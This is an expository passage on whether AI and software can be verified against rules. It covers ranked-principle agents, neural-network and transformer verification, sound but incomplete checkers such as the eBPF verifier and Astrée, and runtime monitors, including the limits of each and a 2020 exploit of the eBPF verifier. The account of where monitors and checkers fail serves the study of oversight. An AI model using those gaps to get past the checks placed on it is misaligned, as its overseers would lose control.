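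Pérez-Acle notes that a machine may be able to generate every program in a class even though no procedure can decide whether a given program belongs to it. A hospital that receives only the finished program might therefore be unable to tell whether the supplier built it by the approved method. It should also ask for the construction steps, or accept only programs whose text shows that they qualify. Pérez-Acle's own example is the class of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, which anyone can recognise by reading them and which comply with all three of his norms.

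Melo and colleagues also describe a way to combine a judge with any system that is certain to stop. The judge checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless substitute that the judge accepts. The combined system is aligned by construction, although it may be less useful. The method requires at least one acceptable output for every input, so it does not cover situations in which every choice breaks a rule. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty, and that decidability does not make a system aligned.

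### Beliefs, plans and ranked principles

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, studied agents that may have no acceptable option. Their agents use the belief–desire–intention architecture, which represents a program's decisions explicitly. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term aims, and intentions are the aims it is currently pursuing. The programmer also writes plans, each with a triggering event, a condition that must hold, and a list of actions.

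*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how the system, called Ethan, works in a case study on unmanned aircraft. A separate planner proposes several plans and labels each one with the ethical principles it would violate. The labels record what kind of collision might happen and whether the aircraft would break the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for aviation. An ethical policy for the current context ranks the plans by the principles they violate, and the agent chooses the least bad plan.

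Suppose an unmanned aircraft and a piloted one are approaching head-on. The Rules of the Air require both to turn right, but the pilot turns left. The unmanned aircraft may hit the other one if it turns right, while turning left breaks the rules but avoids a collision. A policy that ranks collisions as worse than breaches of the rules makes the agent turn left.

Dennis and colleagues used model checking to prove that the agent follows its policy, selecting a plan that violates a principle only when the other available plans are worse. They qualify this in their summary, saying that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

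The agent's choice can be checked mechanically because it depends only on the labels. For a given policy and number of plans, a checker can go through every combination of labels, as in the check of the consequence engine without its grid, and this covers even plans nobody has thought of. Like a fixed input length, the labels leave a finite number of cases to check. Explicit beliefs and plans alone do not make an agent decidable, because an agent that can keep adding beliefs without limit can use them as the tape of a Turing machine.

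The proof's practical value therefore depends on the labels being correct. If the planner does not notice a glider and labels a plan "no collision", the agent may choose that plan and hit the glider even though the proof is valid. The property also compares only "available" plans, so if the planner proposes just one, the agent satisfies the property whatever that plan does.

Pérez-Acle shows that labelling cannot remove the difficulty in general. He proves that replacing programs with simpler descriptions gives exact verdicts only if no description covers both an acceptable and an unacceptable program. If a computer can always work out the description and look up the right verdict for it, the original question was already decidable. Suppose a plan sends a script to the pharmacy's computer, and the patient comes to harm only if the script finishes. No planner can label this plan correctly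 for every script, so the undecidability has moved from the agent to the planner.

The ranking can also be wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024) note in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution, and they argue that collecting the values of the people affected does not guarantee that a system is correct. The proof about the aircraft shows that the agent obeys the policy its designers gave it. This is still useful, because a program's errors in applying a policy can be hard to notice.

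*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends this design for a robot's top-level decisions because a model checker can then examine the agent program directly. It cites another study that encoded the UK Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air and verified that the agent always obeys them. The design requires decision-making that people can inspect, so a neural network cannot make the final choice.

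### Neural networks with fixed weights

A feed-forward neural network passes numbers through a fixed series of layers and then stops. Many such networks use units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One can check such a network for infinitely many inputs at once. Suppose a network reads a pain score x between 0 and 10 and recommends a dose in milligrams:

dose = ReLU(x − 2) − 2 · ReLU(x − 6)

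The rule is that the dose never exceeds 4 mg. There are three cases:

- If x is at most 2, both units output 0, so the dose is 0.
- If x is between 2 and 6, only the first unit is active. The dose is x − 2, which is at most 4.
- If x is above 6, both are active. The dose is 10 − x, which is less than 4.

So the network obeys the rule for every score, including fractions. In general, each ReLU is either active or inactive, and for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs, the output is a linear function of the input. Linear programming, a standard method, can then determine whether any input in that case breaks the rule. The question is therefore decidable, but a network with k ReLUs can have up to 2ᵏ cases.

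In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a method that avoids examining most of these cases. They checked a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Going through all 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, for even one network would have been impossible. They also argued that finding a violation is NP-complete, so a fast method that works for every network is unlikely. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired flaws in that proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single layer.

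These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding errors can make a network misbehave on inputs for which a verifier had certified it. A proof therefore has to cover the arithmetic that the hospital's computer performs.

Rounding has a different effect on transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer reads text of variable length and, at each position, uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from other positions. In a 2025 paper, Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Lange studied whether any text makes a given transformer produce a given output. This question is undecidable if the transformer calculates with exact numbers and the text can have any length. It is decidable if the transformer uses numbers with a fixed number of digits, though some versions provably have no fast method.

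Precision matters because attention can average over the whole text, and each word in a text of n words may contribute 1/n to that average. A transformer with exact numbers can compare word counts in a text of any length, but if it has a fixed number of digits, 1/n rounds to 0 once the text is long enough. In another 2025 paper, Sälzer and other colleagues used such counting to encode polynomial equations in a very simple transformer, and derived undecidability from Matiyasevich's theorem.

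With other forms of attention, the question is decidable but still hard. Pascal Bergsträßer and colleagues studied transformers in which each position takes information from exactly one other position. According to Großmann, they proved in 2026 that verifying even simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it can require memory that grows exponentially with the transformer's size.

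Language models in use have a maximum text length and limited precision, so every question about a single output is decidable in principle. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 fragments, which is too many to check one by one. Checking a language model is also harder than checking the pain network because people want it to follow rules such as "do not help anyone steal", and no one has a formula that correctly classifies every text by that rule.

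### How notes, tools and learning remove a guarantee

Großmann also cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that deciding alignment is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can compute anything a Turing machine can. A feed-forward network needs few additions to become such an architecture. A Turing machine is controlled by a finite table that determines what to write and where to move next from the current state and symbol. A small feed-forward network can compute any such table. If the network can also read and write an unlimited file, and runs again after each change, the whole system is a Turing machine. Someone can still verify each step of the network, but no procedure can decide every question about what such systems eventually do.

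Melo and colleagues describe two loops in agents built on language models. In the inner loop, the model produces one word fragment at a time until it stops by itself or software stops it after a fixed number of fragments. In the outer loop, which may have no limit, the agent runs the model repeatedly and feeds the results back in. Some reasoning systems deliberately extend the inner loop by replacing the model's end signal with the word "Wait".

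A loop also means that the judge may have to examine more than one output at a time. Two outputs that each say "give a dose" may be acceptable separately but break the dose rule together. The judge needs to see only the last six hours to check this rule, but it needs the entire history to check a rule such as "never contradict earlier advice", so its input no longer has a fixed length.

Tools that run code affect decidability even more directly. Franco and Gershenson's relay is a short, fixed program, but its safety depends on whether the tool it calls ever returns an answer. A time limit on each call is not enough if programs can save files for later calls, just as Ethereum's gas limit bounds only one transaction. To keep the agent in a decidable class, its builders would also have to limit the stored files or the total number of calls.

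Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that learning changes the program itself. A proof that a network obeys a rule covers one set of weights, and further training changes those weights. He accepts that their restriction makes it possible to check one fixed configuration, but argues that a general AI needs a guarantee for whatever configuration it turns itself into next.

If learning only adjusts the weights, the new network still belongs to the same class, so the hospital can repeat the check each morning before the robot starts work. Drechsler and Plump similarly propose applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development. The hospital can also choose a design that guarantees the rule holds whatever the weights are. Melo and colleagues mention a network meant to output a probability, whose final step forces any number into the range from 0 to 1. A final step that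 caps every dose at 4 mg works the same way, as long as learning cannot alter it. Gumbau Mezquita's objection is stronger against a system that can redesign all its own parts.

### Whether restricted agents can do the work

Alfonseca and colleagues reject this approach for superintelligent machines. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. But they argue, without proof, that the problems people would want a superintelligent machine to solve, such as epidemics, do not permit such restrictions. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* starts from a similar assumption, that general intelligence presumably needs a system expressive enough for its behaviour to be undecidable.

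The objection is weak against a limit on running time. A forecast of an epidemic is useless if it arrives after the epidemic has ended, so nothing is lost by stopping the program after, say, 10³⁰ steps. A total language such as LOOP can run any computation that ends within a limit one can write down in advance. Total languages do exclude some programs that always stop, including their own interpreters. If a total language could express its own interpreter, it could also express a program that runs the interpreter on any program's text, with that same text as input, and adds 1 to the result. Run on its own text, this program would have to output a number 1 greater than its own output. This loss rarely matters in practice, because a total language can still express an interpreter that stops after a set number of steps.

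A generous time limit barely reduces what an agent can do, but it also does little to help a checker. The restrictions that make checking practical are much tighter, so the objection that they limit an agent's usefulness is stronger. For example, a robot with six states is easy to verify but too simple to plan a vaccination campaign.

Gumbau Mezquita tries to show exactly where general intelligence becomes incompatible with checking. In 1951, Alfred Tarski published a procedure that decides every statement about addition and multiplication of real numbers. No such procedure exists for whole numbers. Gumbau Mezquita argues that narrow AI needs only real-number arithmetic, while general AI needs whole-number arithmetic and so cannot be certified. But Gumbau Mezquita confuses what a system can reason about with what its actions depend on. A ward robot could search for proofs about whole numbers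 without affecting the lockout on its dispenser.

The most promising response to Alfonseca and colleagues is therefore to restrict only the part of the system that acts. Ethan has this structure, with a planner that can be arbitrarily complicated and a verified agent that only compares labels. The lockout is enough for the dose rule. But to check that a vaccination plan will save more people than it harms, the restricted part would need to predict the epidemic about as well as the planner does, and it may then be no easier to verify than the planner.

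## Sound but incomplete checkers in theory and in use

The hospital can use a weaker checker instead of restricting the robots. The theorems rule out a checker that always correctly returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable", but they allow one that returns "acceptable" or "not shown acceptable". Such a checker is sound if it never returns "acceptable" for an unacceptable program. A program that gets "not shown acceptable" may break the rule, or it may keep the rule in a way the checker cannot verify.

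Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that approves nothing is sound. It is harder to build a sound checker that also approves enough useful programs. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives a crude example for the rule that a program must eventually stop. The checker in this example approves only programs that stop within 100 steps, so it rejects every program that stops later.

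### Ranges for the dose counter

In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, a general method for building sound checkers. The checker runs the program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. One simple description is an interval, which gives the lowest and highest value a variable might have. The interval must include every value the variable can take, but it may include others.

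Suppose the checker adds a counter m to each dispensing program, for the minutes since the last dose. A program keeps the dose rule if m is above 360 whenever it gives a dose. One supplier's program uses this counter itself. It starts with m at 361, because the patient has had no dose yet, and does the following every minute:

1. Add 1 to m.
2. If the patient is calling and m is above 360, give a dose and set m to 0.

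The checker works out which values m can have at the start of a minute:

- Before the first minute, m is 361, so the interval is [361, 361].
- A minute later, m is 362, or 0 if the robot gave a dose. The smallest interval containing 0, 361 and 362 is [0, 362].
- The next passes give [0, 363], [0, 364] and so on. To avoid continuing forever, the checker replaces the rising end with infinity, which gives [0, ∞). The Cousots called this step widening.
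- Another pass from [0, ∞) produces no value outside it, so this interval covers every minute of every run.

The robot gives a dose only after the test in step 2 succeeds, when m must be in [361, ∞), so the checker returns "acceptable". It does this after a few passes, although the program itself never stops.

Another supplier's robot counts down the minutes left to wait in a variable w, which starts at 0. Every minute, the checker's counter m goes up by 1, and w goes down by 1 unless it is already 0. If the patient is calling and w is 0, the robot gives a dose, m returns to 0, and w becomes 361.

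This robot waits exactly as long as the first, but the checker does not approve it. The intervals are [0, ∞) for m and [0, 361] for w, and restricting w to 0 does not narrow the interval for m. The checker cannot rule out that w is 0 one minute after a dose, because the intervals do not record that m + w is always at least 361. Antoine Miné later developed a method, called octagons, that also tracks the sums and differences of pairs of variables. It would approve this robot, but it takes more computing time and still fails on programs whose safety depends on, say, the product of two variables.

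### A program that each sound checker misses

Better descriptions reduce false rejections but cannot eliminate them, because no procedure can confirm compliance with the dose rule for every program that complies. Pérez-Acle's Proposition 3.10 shows how to construct, for any sound checker whose text is n bits long, an acceptable program of about n bits that the checker never approves.

Suppose the checker approves a program when some certificate for it passes a test that always finishes. Write a program q as follows:

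1. q builds its own text.
2. q tries every possible certificate in turn, using the checker's test to see whether it certifies q.
3. If a certificate passes, q gives a double dose.

If the checker approved q, q would eventually find the certificate and give the double dose, which would make q unacceptable. A sound checker never approves an unacceptable program, so no certificate for q exists. q therefore searches forever and never gives a dose, so it is acceptable, but the checker never approves it. The text of q is the checker's text plus a fixed set of instructions, so its length is n plus a constant.

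Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers whose texts were 64 to 409 characters long. None of the checkers approved its q, and no q performed the forbidden operation within 100,000 steps. The fixed instructions were up to 949 characters long, so "about n bits" is accurate only for much longer checkers.

Every sound checker for the dose rule misses infinitely many acceptable programs. If it missed only finitely many, adding them to a list of exceptions would produce a procedure that confirms every compliant program.

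The proposition also covers the duty to answer calls, though the printed proof needs a small correction. In that proof, the robot searches for a certificate, stops answering if it finds one, and answers otherwise. An unlimited search would never end, so the robot would never answer anyone. The proof works if the robot tests only the first n candidate certificates before it answers call number n. If a certificate existed, the robot would eventually find it and ignore all later calls, so a sound checker cannot approve the robot. With no certificate to find, the robot answers every call.

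Losing q would not matter in practice, because it never dispenses anything. If someone adds q's search to a good dispensing program, to run in the background, the checker will never approve the combination. But the supplier can delete the search without changing what the robot does, and the checker may approve the shorter program.

So a checker that misses some program texts need not exclude any useful behaviour. Suppose the hospital approves only programs in which a standard lockout routine controls the dispenser and blocks any dose within six hours of the last. A simple text search recognises these programs, and all of them keep the dose rule. Adding the lockout to any acceptable program does not change the doses it gives, because the program never attempts a dose that the lockout would block.

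### What a checker can still guarantee

Let P be the set of acceptable programs, and let O be the programs that the hospital is obliged to admit, perhaps under a contract. A checker that approves the set A meets this obligation without admitting anything unacceptable if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Pérez-Acle's Theorem 4 shows that a checker that always finishes can do this exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P, and that a checker that may run forever on some programs can do it exactly when some confirmable set A does. The proof is that the set a successful checker approves is such an A, and conversely, a procedure that decides or confirms A can serve as the checker. For example, if O contains only programs with the standard lockout, A can be O.

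Making some admissions optional is not always enough. Suppose the hospital must admit every acceptable program whose supplier marks the request as urgent, but may refuse the others. No checker can meet this obligation, because marking every request as urgent would turn the checker into a procedure that confirms compliance for all acceptable programs. Random choices do not help either. If a checker that flips coins never approves an unacceptable program and has some chance of approving each program in O, a deterministic checker can approve every program in O, and no unacceptable one, by trying every sequence of flips.

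Pérez-Acle also measured how many acceptable models a crude choice of A leaves out, using small finite models that can be checked exactly. Of the 2,744 models with three states, 1,850 are acceptable because they never perform the forbidden operation. The simplest safety test, which approves a model only if the operation appears nowhere in it, approves 71.9% of the acceptable models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. The rest contain the operation in a state that no run reaches, and larger models have more room for such states. For a similar confidentiality test, which approves only models that publish nothing, the share of acceptable models approved falls from 35.3% to 10.9%.

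An exact check would avoid all of these false rejections, so undecidability does not explain them. More careful methods can do much better. Pérez-Acle's sound methods determined whether a program was safe for 98.2% of all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions in one small language, and were never wrong. Both results count every model or program equally, so neither predicts how often a checker would reject the programs that suppliers write.

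### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux users can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic, for example. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer, so a checker called the verifier first examines each program and rejects any it cannot prove safe.

*SafeBPF* (2024) describes two passes. The first rejects programs that contain unreachable instructions, unbounded loops or jumps outside the program. It also rejects programs of more than 4,096 instructions, or a million for privileged users. The second pass simulates the program and tracks what kind of value each register holds, such as a number or a memory address. It rejects programs that use a plain number as an address.

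Developers encounter false rejections in practice. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of three popular projects had made to get programs past the verifier. The original program was safe in all 72 cases. Another program, BMC, exceeded the verifier's complexity limits, so its developers had to split it into seven parts. These cases show that false rejections create extra work for developers, but not what share of safe programs the verifier rejects.

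The eBPF verifier can reject a program even when its source code is correct. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives the example of two short functions that the verifier rejects when they are compiled without optimisation, because it treats an address the program needs as a plain number. The error message identifies the instruction where the check failed, but the fault can lie much earlier, so developers have to trace it by hand.

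*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) removes one cause of false rejections. The verifier keeps two descriptions of a number, an interval that contains it and a record of its known binary digits. If the digits show that the number is a multiple of 8 and the interval runs from 9 to 15, no number fits both descriptions, so the program can never reach this point. The standard verifier may still keep checking from there and reject the program because of a later operation. An improved version that looks for such contradictions accepted all five safe test programs that the standard one had rejected.

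The two versions agreed on 5,563 other test cases, including 1,514 that the verifier should reject. This is some evidence that the change does not admit unsafe programs. The other 4,049 cases already passed the standard verifier, so they provide little evidence about how many false rejections remain.

Soundness also depends on the verifier's own code being correct. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that a logical error in that code can let malicious programs through, and that the code is large and changes often. In 2020 Manfred Paul exploited an error in how the verifier tracked ranges of numbers to take control of a Linux computer at the Pwn2Own hacking contest. Even a perfect verifier would check only whether a program endangers the kernel, so a program that discarded every emergency message on the hospital's network could still pass.

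### Flight software with no false alarms

Astrée, a tool from the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, uses abstract interpretation to check control programs written in C. It looks for run-time errors, such as division by zero or overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for its storage space. An overflow caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The ward robot's counter m could also overflow. If it were stored in 16 bits, it would return to 0 after 45 days without a dose, and the robot would then refuse the patient medicine for six hours.

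According to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée reports every possible run-time error and occasionally reports one that cannot happen. It first ran without false alarms on the main flight control software of the Airbus A340. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports that Astrée later analysed the A380's flight control code in 14 hours, also without false alarms.

These results are consistent with Proposition 3.10, because Airbus does not need to fly the programs that Astrée misses. Delmas and Souyris, two Airbus engineers, explain that such precision requires the designers to adapt the tool to a family of programs and users to then adjust it for each program. For example, Astrée has special methods for digital filters, which are common in flight software. *INS*, from the French national research agency (ANR), also attributes the lack of false alarms to specialisation. It describes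 asynchronous software, in which tasks do not run in one fixed order, as much harder.

These accounts of Astrée come from people who built, used or supported it, so they may favour its successes. Still, they show that a sound checker can approve large programs that people depend on. Astrée does not check whether the aircraft responds correctly to the pilot. Checking that would need a separate description of correct flight.

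### Programs that come with proofs

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code in 1996. The supplier sends a formal proof with each program, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Their first examples filtered network traffic, as many eBPF programs do now. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Englert and colleagues demand that producers supply proofs, which would extend this arrangement to intelligent machines.

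The recipient rejects every program that lacks a valid proof, so the number of false rejections depends on how easily suppliers can produce proofs. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) explains that people originally had to construct the proofs by hand, but by 2000 compilers could generate them for certain rules if the program was in a suitable language. Such rules govern, for example, which parts of memory a program may use. To prove that a robot answers every call, a supplier may have to find a new argument for each design.

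This approach also misses the program q that corresponds to its own proof checker, although a stronger formal system could prove q acceptable.

### Deciding every five-state machine

Several incomplete checkers can together settle cases that none could settle alone. The 2024 proof that solved the five-state busy beaver problem combined checkers in this way. There are about 17 trillion Turing machines with five states and two symbols, but many differ only in their state labels or in instructions they never use. Without these duplicates, 181,385,789 remain. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that the proof determines whether each of these machines stops when it starts on a blank tape.

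*Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, though the final proof used different checkers from those in the paper. The project wrote programs called deciders, which answer "halt", "non-halt" or "unknown". Each decider is built to detect one way a machine can run forever, such as repeating the same moves while travelling along the tape. If one decider answers "unknown", another may recognise the pattern. No general decider could handle the last 13 machines, and the collaborators proved separately that each runs forever.

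A hospital can combine sound checkers in the same way and accept a program if any of them approves it. The busy beaver project, however, only had to check a finite list of very small machines. Proposition 3.10 was no obstacle, because a program like q would have to contain the deciders, which do not fit into five states. The task is much harder with six states. Nobody knows whether a six-state machine called Antihydra ever stops, because that depends on a number sequence similar to those in the Collatz conjecture.

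### Stopping the act instead of judging the program

A runtime monitor watches a program while it runs and intervenes if the next act would break a rule. The dispenser's lockout is one. It enforces the dose rule on any program that can reach the drugs only through the dispenser, including programs that no checker can classify. As Hamlen and colleagues explain, monitors can enforce undecidable prohibitions because they intervene only when the forbidden act is about to happen.

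Schneider studied monitors that see only the run so far and stop the program when it violates a rule. He proved that they can enforce only prohibitions. Such a monitor needs a finite record of a violation that nothing later could undo. An unanswered call is not such a violation, since the robot might still answer.

In one of his examples, a seller's program must do nothing except serve a customer who has paid. A monitor can block every other act, but the program can stop and keep the money without violating the prohibition. Similarly, a monitor on the ward could prevent the robot from doing anything except answering a call, but the robot could stand still instead of answering.

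A deadline turns the duty into a prohibition, but stopping the program still does not enforce the duty. If the robot must answer within five minutes, the monitor cannot keep the five minutes from passing. If the deadline is a number of program steps instead, stopping the robot technically satisfies the rule, but the patient gets no answer. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines the theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

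The monitor's response must also comply with the rule. Hamlen and colleagues note that a monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce "never stop", or a rule that the program must do something else before it stops. For example, the robot might have to alert a nurse first.

They also consider changing a program before it runs. The new program must always keep the rule, and if the old program already kept it, the new one must behave equivalently. This works for confidentiality. In their example, a program must not reveal that a secret file exists, so the changed program receives a list of files that omits it. The hospital could run its reporting program with the diagnosis always set to "not infected". The reports then cannot depend on the diagnosis, and if they never did, they stay the same. Nobody has to determine whether the original program kept the rule, which is as hard as determining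 whether a robot answers every call.

No such change can enforce the duty to answer every call eventually, at least if the content of the answers matters. Suppose one could, and that the robot answers each call with a number, such as the expected wait in minutes. All programs can be listed in order, so let e be the robot that answers call number n by running the changed version of program n on that call and adding 1 to its answer. Every changed program answers every call, so e does too, and the change therefore leaves e's answers the same. But e is also on the list, as program k, so its answer to call k is 1 more than its changed version's answer, which is a contradiction.

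A deadline removes this difficulty if some default answer is good enough. The changed robot can page a nurse just before the five minutes run out.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the program? | Can one enforce it by changing the program first? |
|---|---|---|
| Never give a second dose within six hours | Yes | Yes, by adding the lockout |
| Publish the same report whatever the diagnosis | No, because the rule compares two runs | Yes, by hiding the diagnosis |
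| Answer every call within five minutes | No, because time continues | Yes, if paging a nurse counts as an answer |
| Answer every call eventually | No | No, if the content of the answers matters |

### When refusal does harm

Rejecting a program because a checker has not shown it acceptable is safe only if it is permissible to do without that program. A computer can usually run without one more traffic filter. But if a hospital with too few nurses rejects a harmless robot, some patients may call for help and get no answer.

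Suppose 100 suppliers each offer a robot to a different hospital. Two of the robots would each kill a patient with an overdose. A sound checker rejects these two, along with 40 harmless robots that would each have saved a patient whom nobody else could reach in time. Using the checker prevents two deaths but allows 40. Someone who judges only by outcomes would prefer to install all the robots. Many people think killing is worse than failing to save, and might still use the checker. But a hospital also has a duty to care for its patients, so it cannot disregard the 40 deaths.

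Stopping a machine that is already working can be worse than never starting it. A train can usually stop safely, but an aircraft in flight needs its control software, which is a good reason to check that software before take-off. In the Ariane 5 accident, an overflow occurred in a part of the navigation software that served no purpose after lift-off. The navigation computer shut down, as its designers had specified for any such error, and the backup had just done the same. The rocket lost its guidance and broke up. The official inquiry recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data.

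Engineers can reduce the harm by blocking as little as possible. The lockout withholds a dose but still lets the robot answer calls. They can also have a simple program that the checker has approved take over from a complicated one, as in Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed. Both approaches need an acceptable fallback. Withholding the drug may itself be wrong if a patient is in agony four hours after the last dose, so the hospital has to decide in advance who can override the lockout and how the robot will reach that person at night.
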